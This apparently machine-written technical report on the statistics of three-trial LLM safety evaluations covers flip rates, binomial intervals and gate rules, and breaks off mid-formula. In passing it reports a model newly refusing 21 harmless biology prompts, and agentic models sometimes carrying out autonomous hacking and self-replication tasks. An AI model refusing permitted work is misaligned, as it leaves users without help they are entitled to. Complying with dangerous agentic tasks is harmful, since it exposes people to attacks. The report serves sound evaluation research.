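# Sampling variance in small-trial safety evaluations: what three trials per case can and cannot tell a release decision

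## What is a small-trial safety test?

In a small-trial safety test, testers send a language model each request in a fixed set only a few times, often three. A person or a second model labels each answer as acceptable or not, and the testers apply a rule they set beforehand to decide from the labels whether to release the model. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) puts the typical depth of safety benchmarks at one to three answers per request, so three is at the upper end of common practice.

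Testers repeat a request because language models usually produce their answers partly at random. This randomness also makes a handful of answers hard to interpret. For example, a model can pass the test by refusing to help write an email that tricks people into giving away their bank details, then fail the next day by agreeing to help, even though nobody has changed the model.

### From request to response

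A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Having processed the request, the model assigns a score, the logit, to every token in its vocabulary. The sampling software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and starts again, until the response ends. Temperature acts at the conversion step, where, as Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, describes it, it scales the logits before sampling. If token $i$ has logit $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, the softmax formula gives the token's probability:

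$$P_T(i)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At temperature 1, the software samples from the model's probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature widens the gaps between the tokens' probabilities, and at 0 the software always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even.

Suppose the answer to the email request can start with only two tokens, "I" (as in "I can't help with that"), with a logit of 2.2, and "Sure", with a logit of 0. At temperature 1, the odds of "I" over "Sure" are $e^{2.2}$ to $e^0$, or about 9 to 1, so "Sure" starts 10% of answers. Changing the temperature changes these odds without changing the model. Halving it to 0.5 doubles the gap between the scaled logits, so the odds become 81 to 1 and "Sure" starts 1.2% of answers. At temperature 2, the odds are 3 to 1 and "Sure" starts 25% of answers.

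A higher temperature can raise or lower the failure rate. It flattens the probabilities, so when "Sure" is the more likely opening, it produces more refusals. In Broadwater's measurements, the failure rates of three of four models hardly changed between temperature 0 and 0.8, while that of GPT-OSS 20B fell from about 8% to about 3%.

Real models choose among many thousands of tokens, but on harmful requests the choice is often nearly as narrow as in the example. *SDialog* (2025), a paper on a toolkit for building and testing dialogue systems, reports average first-token probabilities for Llama 3 8B Instruct. "I" had a probability of 0.95 on harmful requests, while the most likely first token on harmless ones, "Here", had a probability of only 0.26. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B refused 91 harmful requests under greedy decoding, and 87 of the refusals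 began with "I'm sorry, but I".

### Why one token can matter so much

A model computes each new token from the text so far, including the tokens it has already written, so a response tends to continue the way it began. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* by writing the openings themselves. A base version of Llama 2 7B, without safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions. When the researchers forced each answer to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share fell to 2.1%. They also made safety-trained models begin their responses with the first tokens of a harmful answer. As they supplied more of these tokens, the rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50%.

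These are older models, and a forced opening shows what follows an unlucky token, not how often sampling produces one. Howard and colleagues' newer results also qualify the picture in which the first token decides everything. From a model's internal activations at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything, a simple linear classifier could predict almost perfectly whether the greedy answer would be a refusal, and this held for all seven models they tried. So the request itself largely settles which answer is likeliest. It doesn't settle what each draw will be. When Howard and colleagues sampled at temperature 2, the models kept on average 91.9% of the refusals they had given under greedy decoding. (Temperature 2 is a harsh setting, and the loss at temperature 1 needn't be anywhere near as large.)

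A response can also change direction after its opening. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) took answers by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, swapped individual tokens for other likely ones, and sampled many continuations from each point. On one factual question, the continuations mostly gave the correct answer up to the 34th token, then shifted abruptly to a wrong one. Some of the tokens that redirected a text were punctuation marks. The study tested general tasks rather than refusals, but models generate both kinds of text in the same way, and a response that opens with an apology can still end up supplying the email.

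A request therefore has a failure probability, $p$, rather than a single fixed answer. This is the long-run share of responses that fail when the model, the request and all settings stay the same. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) formally define the same quantity as the probability that a given judge will label a model's sampled response to a given request as harmful. They sampled 10,000 responses at temperature 1 to each of 313 harmful requests, none of them disguised by a jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests under greedy decoding, but 74.0% of the requests drew at least one harmful response in 10,000 samples. For Phi-4, the figures were 1.0% and 27.1%.

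That is good evidence that $p$ is often small but not zero, at least in small open models. The exact shares are somewhat uncertain, because a judge that mislabels even one response in several thousand would raise the second figure. Failures can also be more common. Larsen found that between 18% and 28% of harmful requests, depending on the model, changed label at least once over 20 runs at various temperatures.

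### Trials, judges and counts

In this report, a *case* is one test request and the behaviour it should produce. A *trial* is one fresh response to a case, scored pass or fail. The *judge* is the person or model that scores each trial. A *count* gives passes over trials for one case, so 2/3 means two passes and one failure. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses nearly the same terms, but calls a case a "task" and a judge a "grader".

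A model passes a case by refusing a harmful request or by actually helping with a harmless one. A serious test includes both kinds of request, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on harmful requests alone. Anthropic more generally advises testing both where a behaviour should occur and where it shouldn't. The examples here use only harmful requests, so a failure always means that the model didn't refuse.

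Even then, someone has to decide what counts as a failure. Larsen's judge labelled each response as refusing, complying, or giving limited information with caveats. Angell and colleagues used a judge that scores responses from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted scores of 0.75 or higher as harmful. A gate needs a yes or a no, so intermediate responses have to be counted as either passes or failures, and that choice can matter more than sampling noise. Broadwater labelled 9,000 responses from Google's Gemma 3N E4B and found a failure rate of 5.4% when only harmful content counted as failure and 19.5% when every non-refusal did. The failure probability of a case therefore depends on the model, the request, the temperature and the judge.

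Given a settled definition of failure, the usual statistical model treats the trials of a case as independent Bernoulli trials. A Bernoulli trial has two possible outcomes with fixed probabilities, here $p$ for a failure and $1-p$ for a pass. Independence means that, once $p$ is given, the outcome of one trial carries no information about the next. The number of passes $K$ in $n$ trials then follows the binomial formula:

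$$P(K=k)=\binom{n}{k}(1-p)^{k}\,p^{\,n-k}$$

The term $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of orders in which $k$ passes and $n-k$ failures can occur. Suppose the model fails the email request one time in ten. Three trials give 3/3, and so miss the failure, with probability $0.9^3$, or 72.9%. They give 2/3 in 24.3% of tests, 1/3 in 2.7% and 0/3 in 0.1%. Three trials can also miss more frequent failures. In Anthropic's illustration, an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts succeeds three times in a row about 42% of the time.

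Independence is a reasonable assumption if every trial starts a new conversation with the same settings and a new random draw. But Anthropic warns that leftover files, cached data and exhausted memory can make several trials fail together for reasons unrelated to the model. Broadwater calls independence a practical approximation and names transient effects in the serving system as another possible cause of correlation. Correlated trials carry less information than the same number of independent ones. In the extreme case, where the software returns one stored response three times, the three trials give no more information than one.

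The formula also applies to only one case at a time, because different requests have different failure probabilities. Treating all the responses in a test as draws with a common $p$ assumes that the cases are alike.

### The gate

This report uses one invented example throughout. A developer tests a model on 40 harmful requests, with three trials each at temperature 1, for a total of 120 responses. Forty requests is a realistic number, since Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks. That advice is for early development, when changes have large effects, and Anthropic says more mature systems may need bigger suites. Temperature 1 leaves the model's probabilities unscaled. Angell and colleagues used it for that 10,000-sample experiment, but Broadwater regards it as a stress setting and goes no higher than 0.8 when comparing models.

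A *gate* is the rule, fixed in advance, that turns the 40 counts into a decision. Three such rules will recur:

- The *all-pass rule* blocks the model if any trial of any case fails. One bad response in 120 is enough.
- The *majority rule* passes a case if more than half its trials pass, so 2/3 is good enough and 1/3 is not. The model passes if every case does.
- The *pooled-rate rule* ignores which case a failure came from and passes the model if the share of passes over all trials reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 95%, the model needs at least 114 passes out of 120.

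The rules can disagree about the same data, as three invented results show.

| Result over 40 cases | Passes out of 120 | All-pass | Majority | Pooled-rate (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 cases at 3/3, 4 at 2/3 | 116 | block | release | release |
| 38 cases at 3/3, 2 at 1/3 | 116 | block | block | release |
| 33 cases at 3/3, 7 at 2/3 | 113 | block | release | block |

The first two results contain the same number of failures, and the majority rule treats them differently only because the failures in the second result occur repeatedly on the same cases. Whether that should matter depends on what the developer wants to know, and people use a gate to answer at least three different questions.

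They may want to know how the model behaves on one particular case, such as a request for a dangerous recipe. That depends on a single $p$, and only three of the 120 responses measure it directly. Even an exact value of $p$ might not hold for other wordings of the same request. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording, with no adversarial intent, can change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude.

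They may instead want the average failure rate, which is the mean of the 40 failure probabilities. All 120 responses help estimate it. But this average matches the failure rate users will encounter only if the testers chose cases that resemble what users send, in roughly the right proportions. A list of 40 harmful requests is rarely assembled that way.

The remaining question is whether any case is bad, meaning that its failure probability exceeds some limit, perhaps 10%. The answer depends on the largest of the 40 probabilities, which an average can hide. For example, one model might fail each of the 40 requests 2.5% of the time, while another always fails one request and never fails the rest. Both average three failures per 120 responses, or 2.5%. The second model gets exactly 117 passes (97.5%) in every test, so the pooled-rate rule always releases it, while the other two rules always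 block it. The first model has no case near the 10% limit, but the all-pass rule blocks it whenever any response fails. Whether that is an error depends on which of the three questions the developer meant to ask.

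## How often does a model change its answer to the same harmful request?

Real models fall between those two invented ones. They answer most harmful requests the same way every time, but their answers to a minority of requests change from run to run. Researchers usually measure that minority by the flip rate, the share of cases whose label changes at least once over repeated trials.

A flip rate is hard to interpret without the number of trials per case. A case that fails one time in ten shows both passes and failures in 27% of three-trial tests, 41% of five-trial tests and 88% of 20-trial tests. Flip rates from studies that ran different numbers of trials per case therefore aren't comparable. A flip rate also doesn't measure the share of responses that fail.

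### Twenty runs per request

The most detailed flip rates come from Larsen, who sent 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request at temperatures 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, with five random seeds at each temperature, totaling 70,080 responses. (A seed is the number that starts the software's random draws, so a new seed gives a new trial.) The requests ask for harmful things without disguise. The paper's October 2026 revision lists their sources as two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, while the first version listed a different one, BeaverTails.

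The judge, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, labeled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Any change between these labels counts as a flip.

| Model | Flip rate over 20 runs | Requests on which fewer than 16 of 20 runs agree | Share of responses that refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 6.7% | 78.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 12.0% | 81.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 10.4% | 79.3% |
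| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 11.8% | 92.5% |

Qwen 3 refused most often and also changed its answer most often, so a higher refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean more consistent answers. Only 7.5% of its responses were something other than a refusal. Even if all of these were for requests where its answer changed, those requests still drew a refusal in at least 73% of runs on average. A three-trial test would often record only refusals for such requests and miss the change. Gemma refused least often and changed its answer least often. Its results imply that at least 3% of the requests got the same permissive label in all 20 runs, which is consistent but not safe.

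With five seeds at each temperature, the four models' average flip rate rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. If the 40 requests in the running example resembled Larsen's, about eight would change label within five trials at temperature 1.

These figures overstate the problem for a release gate, which needs only two labels, refusal and compliance. Larsen recomputed the flip rates with two labels. The average over all 20 runs fell from 24.9% to 17.8% when partial answers counted as compliance, and to 11.4% when they counted as refusals. Out of 40 requests, five to seven would flip over 20 runs, rather than ten. So a good part of the instability in the original figures comes from requests that switch between a refusal and a partial answer.

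### How much of the flipping comes from the judge

Depending on the model, 5% to 12% of requests flipped at temperature 0, although in principle none should. The wording of the responses also varied, probably because of small rounding differences in the graphics processors' arithmetic. Llama gave five identical responses to 73.4% of the requests, but Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%.

But the identical responses also allow a check on the judge, because when all five texts match byte for byte, the model can't have caused any difference in their labels. Larsen found mixed labels on one of 643 such requests for Llama (0.2%) and nine of 154 for Qwen 2.5 (5.8%).

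Those nine make up a ninth of the 81 flips that Qwen 2.5 showed at temperature 0, and Larsen treats this share as a lower bound. If the judge was equally inconsistent on the other 722 requests, it would have produced mixed labels on about 51 requests in all, well over half of the 81. That estimate is uncertain because it relies on only nine events, and responses that come out identical five times may not be typical. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably made its labels less consistent.

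Larsen also compared two judges, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B, on the responses of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5. The judges agreed on 89.1% of labels and most often disagreed when Claude labeled a response a partial answer and Llama labeled it a refusal. When Larsen kept only the responses on which both judges agreed, the flip rate (the share of requests whose label changed) fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen notes that this drop isn't an estimate of judge error, because the filter also removes responses that are ambiguous. The filter may also keep errors that the two judges share.

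### Which requests are borderline

The least stable requests in Larsen's set mostly concern copyright, such as those for song lyrics or passages from books. The models sometimes refused, sometimes gave part of the text with a disclaimer and sometimes gave all of it. One example in the paper's first version drew 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones in 20 runs. Larsen suggests that safety training leaves copyright particularly ambiguous. This seems plausible, but the study didn't test it.

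Beyond copyright, the wording of a request only weakly predicts whether a model will change its answer. In the first version, requests with blunt words such as "bomb" or "hack" were slightly more stable (a correlation of 0.18 with the stability score), and requests of several sentences were slightly less stable (−0.21). A classifier that used such features ranked a random unstable request above a random stable one 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Testers therefore have to run their cases to find out which ones are borderline.

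The mix of requests can affect the flip rate as much as the choice of model. A developer who tests only bomb recipes and break-ins should expect fewer flips than Larsen found, and one who includes song lyrics may see more. Whether song lyrics belong in a safety gate is a separate decision, best made before the test rather than after a noisy result.

When a model complied with a harmful request once, it often did so in many of its runs. Larsen looked at the 454 pairs of request and model, out of 3,504, that showed full compliance at least once. The median expected number of attempts needed to get the first compliance was two, which corresponds to complying in half of all runs. For 69% of the pairs, it was five or fewer. Three trials would usually catch the median case, since a model that complies half the time does so at least once in 87.5% of three-trial tests. If it complies one time in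 five, the chance drops to 49%.

This is only limited reassurance, because 20 runs mostly reveal frequent failures. A request that fails one time in a thousand has about a 2% chance of failing at least once in 20 runs. Angell and colleagues sampled each request 10,000 times and found failures on most requests for Llama 3.1 8B. A study with 20 runs per request, as in Larsen's, would have missed many of those.

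### Are three samples enough for "95% reliability"?

Larsen recommends at least three samples per request and says this gives 95% reliability. A developer who already runs three trials might read this as an endorsement, so it matters what the 95% measures.

Larsen randomly drew a few of the 20 labels that Llama 3.1 8B had received on each request and checked whether their majority label matched that of all 20. Larsen also did this separately at each temperature, using the majority label of the five seeds as the reference. For the 8B model, Llama 3.1 70B assigned the labels.

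| Samples drawn | All temperatures, out of 20 | Temperature 0, out of 5 | Temperature 0.3, out of 5 | Temperature 0.7, out of 5 | Temperature 1, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| 3 | 95.1% | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| 5 | 96.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 97.8% | – | – | – | – |

The 100% figures are uninformative because they compare five seeds with themselves. The three-seed figures are also inflated, though less so, because the three seeds are among the five they are compared with. If a case fails 30% of the time and the only labels are pass and fail, three trials drawn from a set of five give the same majority as the whole set about 87% of the time. A developer who repeats the test next week would be running three fresh trials, which match the majority of a separate set of five only 69% of the time.

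A more basic problem is that treating the majority label as the truth hides failures that occur in a minority of trials. When the model helps with a harmful request 30% of the time, the correct majority label is still "refusal", so a test that returns this label scores as reliable. If a request fails on exactly one of the five seeds, any three seeds have a refusing majority, so the method counts every possible draw as a success. Larsen's table therefore measures how well a few samples predict the model's usual response, but a safety gate mostly needs to detect occasional failures.

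The average also includes hundreds of requests whose label never changed, which is why a single sample already reaches 90.3% at temperature 1. The 5.2% of requests mismatched with three seeds must all be ones whose label changed within the five. If about a fifth of requests changed label, the average across the four models, then three seeds gave the wrong majority label on roughly a quarter of those.

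The revised paper also gives inconsistent advice. Its abstract now ties the number of samples to the temperature, but its discussion and conclusion still recommend a minimum of three. At temperature 1, three seeds fall just short of 95% even on Larsen's measure. The table does support the claim that three samples are modestly better than one for guessing a model's usual answer.

### A hundred trials per request

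Broadwater's two overlapping stress-testing papers sample each request more times and measure failure rates rather than flips. One is the paper on accelerated stress testing that the previous section drew on, and the other is its companion, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026). Both describe the same two phases.

In the first phase, one small model, Gemma 3N E4B, answered each request 100 times at each temperature. On average it failed on about 5.5% of responses at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1. The rise is small next to Larsen's flip rate, which more than doubled over the same range. The models and requests differ, but the two results would be compatible even if they didn't, because an average failure rate can stay steady while the counts for individual requests become much noisier. Suppose that at temperature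 0 one request always fails and four never do. If at temperature 1 the first fails 80% of the time and the others 5%, the average failure rate is still 20%, but all five requests can now flip.

Broadwater counts a response as a failure unless the judge, GPT-4o-mini, labels it safe and coherent. Failures therefore include harmful content, incoherent text, and any answer to a harmful request that lacks an explicit refusal, even if the answer is harmless. For GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, 7.8% of responses in the second phase failed at temperature 0, but 6.1% were gibberish and only about 1.3% were harmful. Gemma failed 2.5 times as often as GPT-OSS under the full definition, 4.2 times as often when only harmful content counted, and 11.4 times as often when harmful content and non-refusals counted but plain gibberish didn't.

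The second phase compared shallow and deep testing on GPT-4o, GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. It used five requests from each of 18 risk categories, or 90 in total, although the companion paper gives the total as about 225. The shallow test took three samples per request at temperature 0. The deep test took 100 samples per request at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8.

Broadwater's companion paper reports that in the shallow test, 14.4% of responses failed and 81.7% of the pairs of request and model had no failures. If every response had failed independently with the same 14.4% probability, only about 63% of the pairs would have had no failures. The other 18.3% of pairs failed on 79% of their samples on average, or 2.4 times out of three. So at temperature 0, most observed failures came from requests that a model failed repeatedly, and results varied much more between cases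 than within them.

Deep testing left fewer clean requests for every model, and Broadwater concludes that shallow testing understates risk. This is true of the number of cases that can fail, but not of the average failure rate. A case that fails 5% of the time looks clean in 86% of three-trial tests and in 0.6% of 100-trial tests. But three trials show, on average, the same share of failures as 100 do, with more scatter, so a shallow test is roughly as likely to overstate the failure rate as to understate it.

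This makes the most striking comparison in the first paper hard to accept as it stands. With three samples per request, Gemma scored 0.978 and GPT-OSS 0.989 on a scale that gives a safe response 1 point, a non-refusal half a point and a harmful or incoherent response nothing. With 100 samples per request, 19.5% of Gemma's responses and 7.8% of GPT-OSS's failed. Scoring those responses on the same scale gives about 0.876 and 0.924. Three samples of each of the 90 requests should give similar scores, because the sampling error of an average over 270 responses is below 0.02, but the gaps are several times that size. Something other than the number of samples must have contributed, perhaps a difference in how the scores were calculated, so the comparison doesn't show what three trials miss.

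### When the model itself changes

In all these tests the model stayed the same from trial to trial. Developers also retrain models and want to know whether the new version is as safe as the old one. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) examines how far such a comparison can be trusted after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, usually to suit a model to a particular job.

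The team fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on ordinary instruction data with no safety-related questions. They repeated each training run with five random seeds and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. This gave 150 versions, including some trained on answers that Llama wrote itself. Each version responded to 440 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a public benchmark. Its harmfulness score was the share of requests for which it gave substantial content that directly helped.

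In one part of the study, the researchers ran the whole benchmark five times at temperature 0.7 without changing the model. They thought the scores varied enough that a lucky or unlucky run could change someone's conclusion about a model. Scores generally varied more after fine-tuning. One likely reason is that fine-tuning moved many requests from near-certain refusal towards a 50% chance of refusal, where the outcome is least predictable. In one example, a fine-tuned model scolded the user for requesting abuse aimed at Asian students, then wrote the abuse on another run.

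The training seed also affected the scores. After four passes through one dataset, with only the seed changed, Llama scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a gap of about 40 requests out of 440. Random sampling of the answers explains some of this gap, but probably not all. At scores around that level, sampling would typically produce a spread of at most 0.05 between the highest and lowest of five versions, and the scores also differed between seeds at temperature 0. This is the most extreme example Fraser and colleagues report, so the usual gap is smaller.

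Fine-tuning had a larger effect than either kind of noise. Every model became substantially more harmful after fine-tuning on each of the ordinary datasets. So repeated trials aren't always needed to see that safety has got worse. They matter when the change is a few percentage points, as it may well be when a developer compares two candidate versions. A clean result for one version is also weak evidence about the next one from the same recipe. According to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), conclusions about fine-tuning can change with the benchmark and the judge, so the choice of test adds uncertainty too.

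### Do large models flip too?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small or older models, and Larsen leaves open whether larger ones behave the same way. No published study seems to have repeated Larsen's design on the large models of 2026, and the existing repeated-trial data conflict.

*RefusalBench* (2026) reports the steadiest behaviour. It tested three versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus five times each on 141 biology prompts, which ranged from harmless research questions to ones with dangerous uses. Between versions 4.5 and 4.6, only 6 of 705 matched pairs of trials differed. A prompt that both versions refused half the time would produce about 2.5 mismatches in five pairs, so the set can't have contained many such prompts. Version 4.7 refused 23 more prompts, 21 of them harmless. The change shows up in 112 pairs of trials, out of a possible 115 for 23 prompts with five trials each,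 so the new version refused these prompts almost every time and its predecessor almost never did.

On a set like this, three trials would give nearly the same results as 30. This may not generalise, because the prompts cover one field and most of the new refusals were overcautious mistakes. Five trials are also too few to reveal a compliance rate of 1%.

Some of the consistency of commercial systems may come from separate filters that the provider runs before or after the language model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes blocks by these filters from the model's own refusals. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, a filter blocked Opus 5 on 17.4% of prompts, and the model itself refused a further 6.2%. A filter that classifies only the request could give the same result on every trial, however much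 the model's own answers vary. The same study sampled prompts four times on several frontier models, including Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to find prompts that drew both refusals and answers.

When a large model acts as an agent, its answers look far less consistent, and it can refuse a dangerous task in one run and carry it out in another. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), GPT-5.4 refused to take part in 46 of 82 runs, GPT-5.1 in 42 of 127 and Claude Opus 4.6 in 4 of 40. If all of GPT-5.4's runs began from the same instructions, it had about a 56% chance of refusing each time, and three trials would have shown three refusals about 18% of the time. If the instructions varied, some of the variation in its answers reflects differences between tasks.

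## What do 0/3, 1/3, 2/3 and 3/3 say about one case?

With 82 runs of one task, a tester can estimate a refusal rate fairly closely. A three-trial test leaves only four possible counts per case, and any failure probability strictly between 0 and 1 can produce each of them. For three independent trials, the binomial formula reduces to four terms:

$$P(3/3)=(1-p)^3\qquad P(2/3)=3p(1-p)^2$$
$$P(1/3)=3p^2(1-p)\qquad P(0/3)=p^3$$

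The table gives their values for five failure probabilities.

| Failure probability $p$ | 3/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.0% | 2.9% | 0.03% | 0.0001% |
| 10% | 72.9% | 24.3% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 51.2% | 38.4% | 9.6% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 0.8% | 9.6% | 38.4% | 51.2% |

A tester knows the count and wants to estimate $p$, so the useful comparisons are within each column. A count of 2/3 barely helps to tell a case that fails half the time from one that fails one time in ten, because the first is only about 1.5 times as likely to produce it. A count of 3/3 is better evidence on that question, since the case that fails one time in ten produces it almost six times as often. But 3/3 hardly helps to distinguish a failure probability of 10% from one of 1%, which is often the difference a safety tester cares about.

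At $p=0.5$, the counts 1/3 and 2/3 each have a probability of 3/8, so the same case can easily get 2/3 on Monday and 1/3 on Tuesday.

### Intervals for a single count

A confidence interval turns a count into a range of plausible values for the true pass rate, $\theta = 1-p$. The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called "exact", uses the binomial formula directly. At the 95% level, it excludes any $\theta$ for which the probability of a count at least as high as the observed one, or of a count at least as low, is below 2.5%.

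After 3/3, no higher count is possible, so the interval extends to 1. Its lower end solves $\theta^3=0.025$, which gives 0.29. After 2/3, the lower end is the pass rate at which two or more passes have a 2.5% chance:

$$3\theta^2(1-\theta)+\theta^3=0.025$$

For 2/3, the lower end of the interval is 0.09. The upper end is the pass rate at which two or fewer passes have a 2.5% chance, so $1-\theta^3=0.025$ and $\theta$ is 0.99.

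The more familiar method is the normal approximation. It takes the observed pass rate $\hat\theta$ and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

$$\hat\theta\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)}{n}}$$

This relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many independent draws roughly follow a bell curve, but three draws aren't many. The table gives 95% intervals for the pass rate by both methods and two others.

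| Count | Clopper–Pearson | Wilson | Bayesian, uniform prior | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0/3 | 0 to 0.71 | 0 to 0.56 | 0.01 to 0.60 | 0 to 0 |
| 1/3 | 0.01 to 0.91 | 0.06 to 0.79 | 0.07 to 0.81 | −0.20 to 0.87 |
| 2/3 | 0.09 to 0.99 | 0.21 to 0.94 | 0.19 to 0.93 | 0.13 to 1.20 |
| 3/3 | 0.29 to 1 | 0.44 to 1 | 0.40 to 0.99 | 1 to 1 |

The Clopper–Pearson intervals for all four counts include a pass rate of 50%. Even the interval for 3/3 includes failure rates as high as 71%.

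The normal approximation gives an impossible result after 2/3, when its interval extends above a pass rate of 1. After 3/3, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, as if three passes proved that the model never fails. For a case that fails one time in ten, the interval contains the true rate only when the count is 2/3, which happens in 24.3% of tests. For any true rate strictly between 0 and 1, a "95%" normal interval from three trials contains that rate at most 75% of the time.

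Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured this kind of failure by simulation in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1 and generated 200 datasets from each rate at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 results. They checked how often each method's interval contained the true rate. The normal approximation's 95% intervals contained it less than 95% of the time at small sizes, and only 92.5% of the time even with 100 results. Their datasets consist of different questions answered once each, but the arithmetic is the same for repeated trials of one case.

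The bootstrap, which redraws the observed results at random many times and measures the spread, did badly too. With a count of 3/3, every redraw gives three passes, so the bootstrap interval also has zero width. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also warns against bootstrap intervals for small evaluations. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

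Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. Wilson's method also starts from a bell curve, but it computes the standard error from each candidate value of $\theta$ instead of from the observed rate, so the interval can't shrink to a single point or leave the range from 0 to 1. The Bayesian method starts with a prior, a distribution over the possible values of $\theta$, and updates it with the count. Their prior is uniform, meaning that every pass rate is equally plausible beforehand. They consider Clopper–Pearson too wide, and with three trials its nominal 95% intervals do contain the true rate at least 97.5% of the time.

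For one safety case with three trials, however, Clopper–Pearson is still the better choice. The recommended methods did well on average over pass rates from 0 to 1, but most safety cases have pass rates near 1. If a case fails 5% of the time, the Wilson interval contains the true pass rate only after a 3/3 result, which happens in 86% of tests. If a case fails one time in a thousand, the uniform-prior interval never contains the true pass rate of 0.999, because its upper limit is 0.994 even after 3/3. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports a milder form of the same weakness. In that paper, Wilson coverage is usually within 2.5 percentage points of 95%, but it falls to 89% with 11 results and a true rate of 0.95.

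### Is a case at 2/3 safer than one at 1/3?

Two cases that each fail half the time get different counts in 69% of tests, so three trials are too few to rank cases reliably or to classify a 2/3 case as mostly safe and a 1/3 case as mostly unsafe.

Fisher's exact test is a standard check of whether two counts differ by more than chance would explain. It assumes that both cases have the same failure probability and holds the total number of passes fixed. With counts of 1/3 and 2/3, there are three passes among six trials, and 20 equally likely ways to choose which trials pass. Nine of them give 1/3 and 2/3, nine give the same counts the other way round, and two put all three passes in one case. The p-value, which is not the failure probability $p$, is the share of arrangements whose split is no more likely than the observed one. Here that includes all 20 arrangements, so the p-value is 1.0,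 the weakest possible evidence of a difference.

Fisher's test gives a two-sided p-value of 2/20, or 0.10, for 0/3 against 3/3, and no pair of three-trial counts can reach the usual threshold of 0.05. The test is known to be overcautious with so little data. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues with three results per model, 43.5% of the intervals derived from it for the odds ratio, which compares two success rates, were infinitely wide. A less cautious calculation doesn't fix the total number of successes. Two cases with the same success rate $p$ then split 0/3 and 3/3, in either direction, with probability $2p^3(1-p)^3$, which is never more than 1/32, or about 3%. So 0/3 against 3/3 is real evidence of a difference, at least if the tester chose those two cases before seeing the counts. With 40 cases there are 780 possible pairs, so a tester who chooses afterwards could find such a split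 by chance.

A Bayesian comparison estimates the probability that the case at 2/3 really has a higher pass rate than the case at 1/3. With uniform priors, that probability is about 0.76. For 3/3 against 0/3, it is 0.99. This doesn't contradict Fisher's test, which answers a different question. Before any trials, the two cases were equally likely to be the safer one, and the counts raise the probability for the case at 2/3 from 50% to 76%. A developer who had to pick the safer case should pick the one at 2/3, and would be wrong about one time in four.

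To tell true pass rates of 1/3 and 2/3 apart reliably, the tester needs many more trials. Suppose the test should detect the difference 80% of the time and raise a false alarm 5% of the time. The normal approximation, which is acceptable at this size, gives the number of trials per case:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left[\theta_1(1-\theta_1)+\theta_2(1-\theta_2)\right]}{(\theta_1-\theta_2)^2}$$

Telling apart two cases with rates of 1/3 and 2/3 takes about $n = 32$ trials per case, even though that is a large difference in behaviour. Telling apart failure rates of 5% and 10% takes about 430 trials per case.

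### What the other cases add

A tester who has run 40 cases can also use the other 39 results to interpret one case's count. If those 39 all came back at 3/3, the remaining 2/3 probably belongs to a mostly safe case that had an unlucky trial. If half the cases failed repeatedly, the same 2/3 looks more like a case that fails often but passed twice by luck.

A prior can carry this information. The usual choice is a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $a$ and $b$. When it describes the failure probability, it works as if the tester had already seen $a$ failures and $b$ passes, and neither has to be a whole number. After $f$ failures in three trials, the estimated failure probability is:

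$$\frac{a+f}{a+b+3}$$

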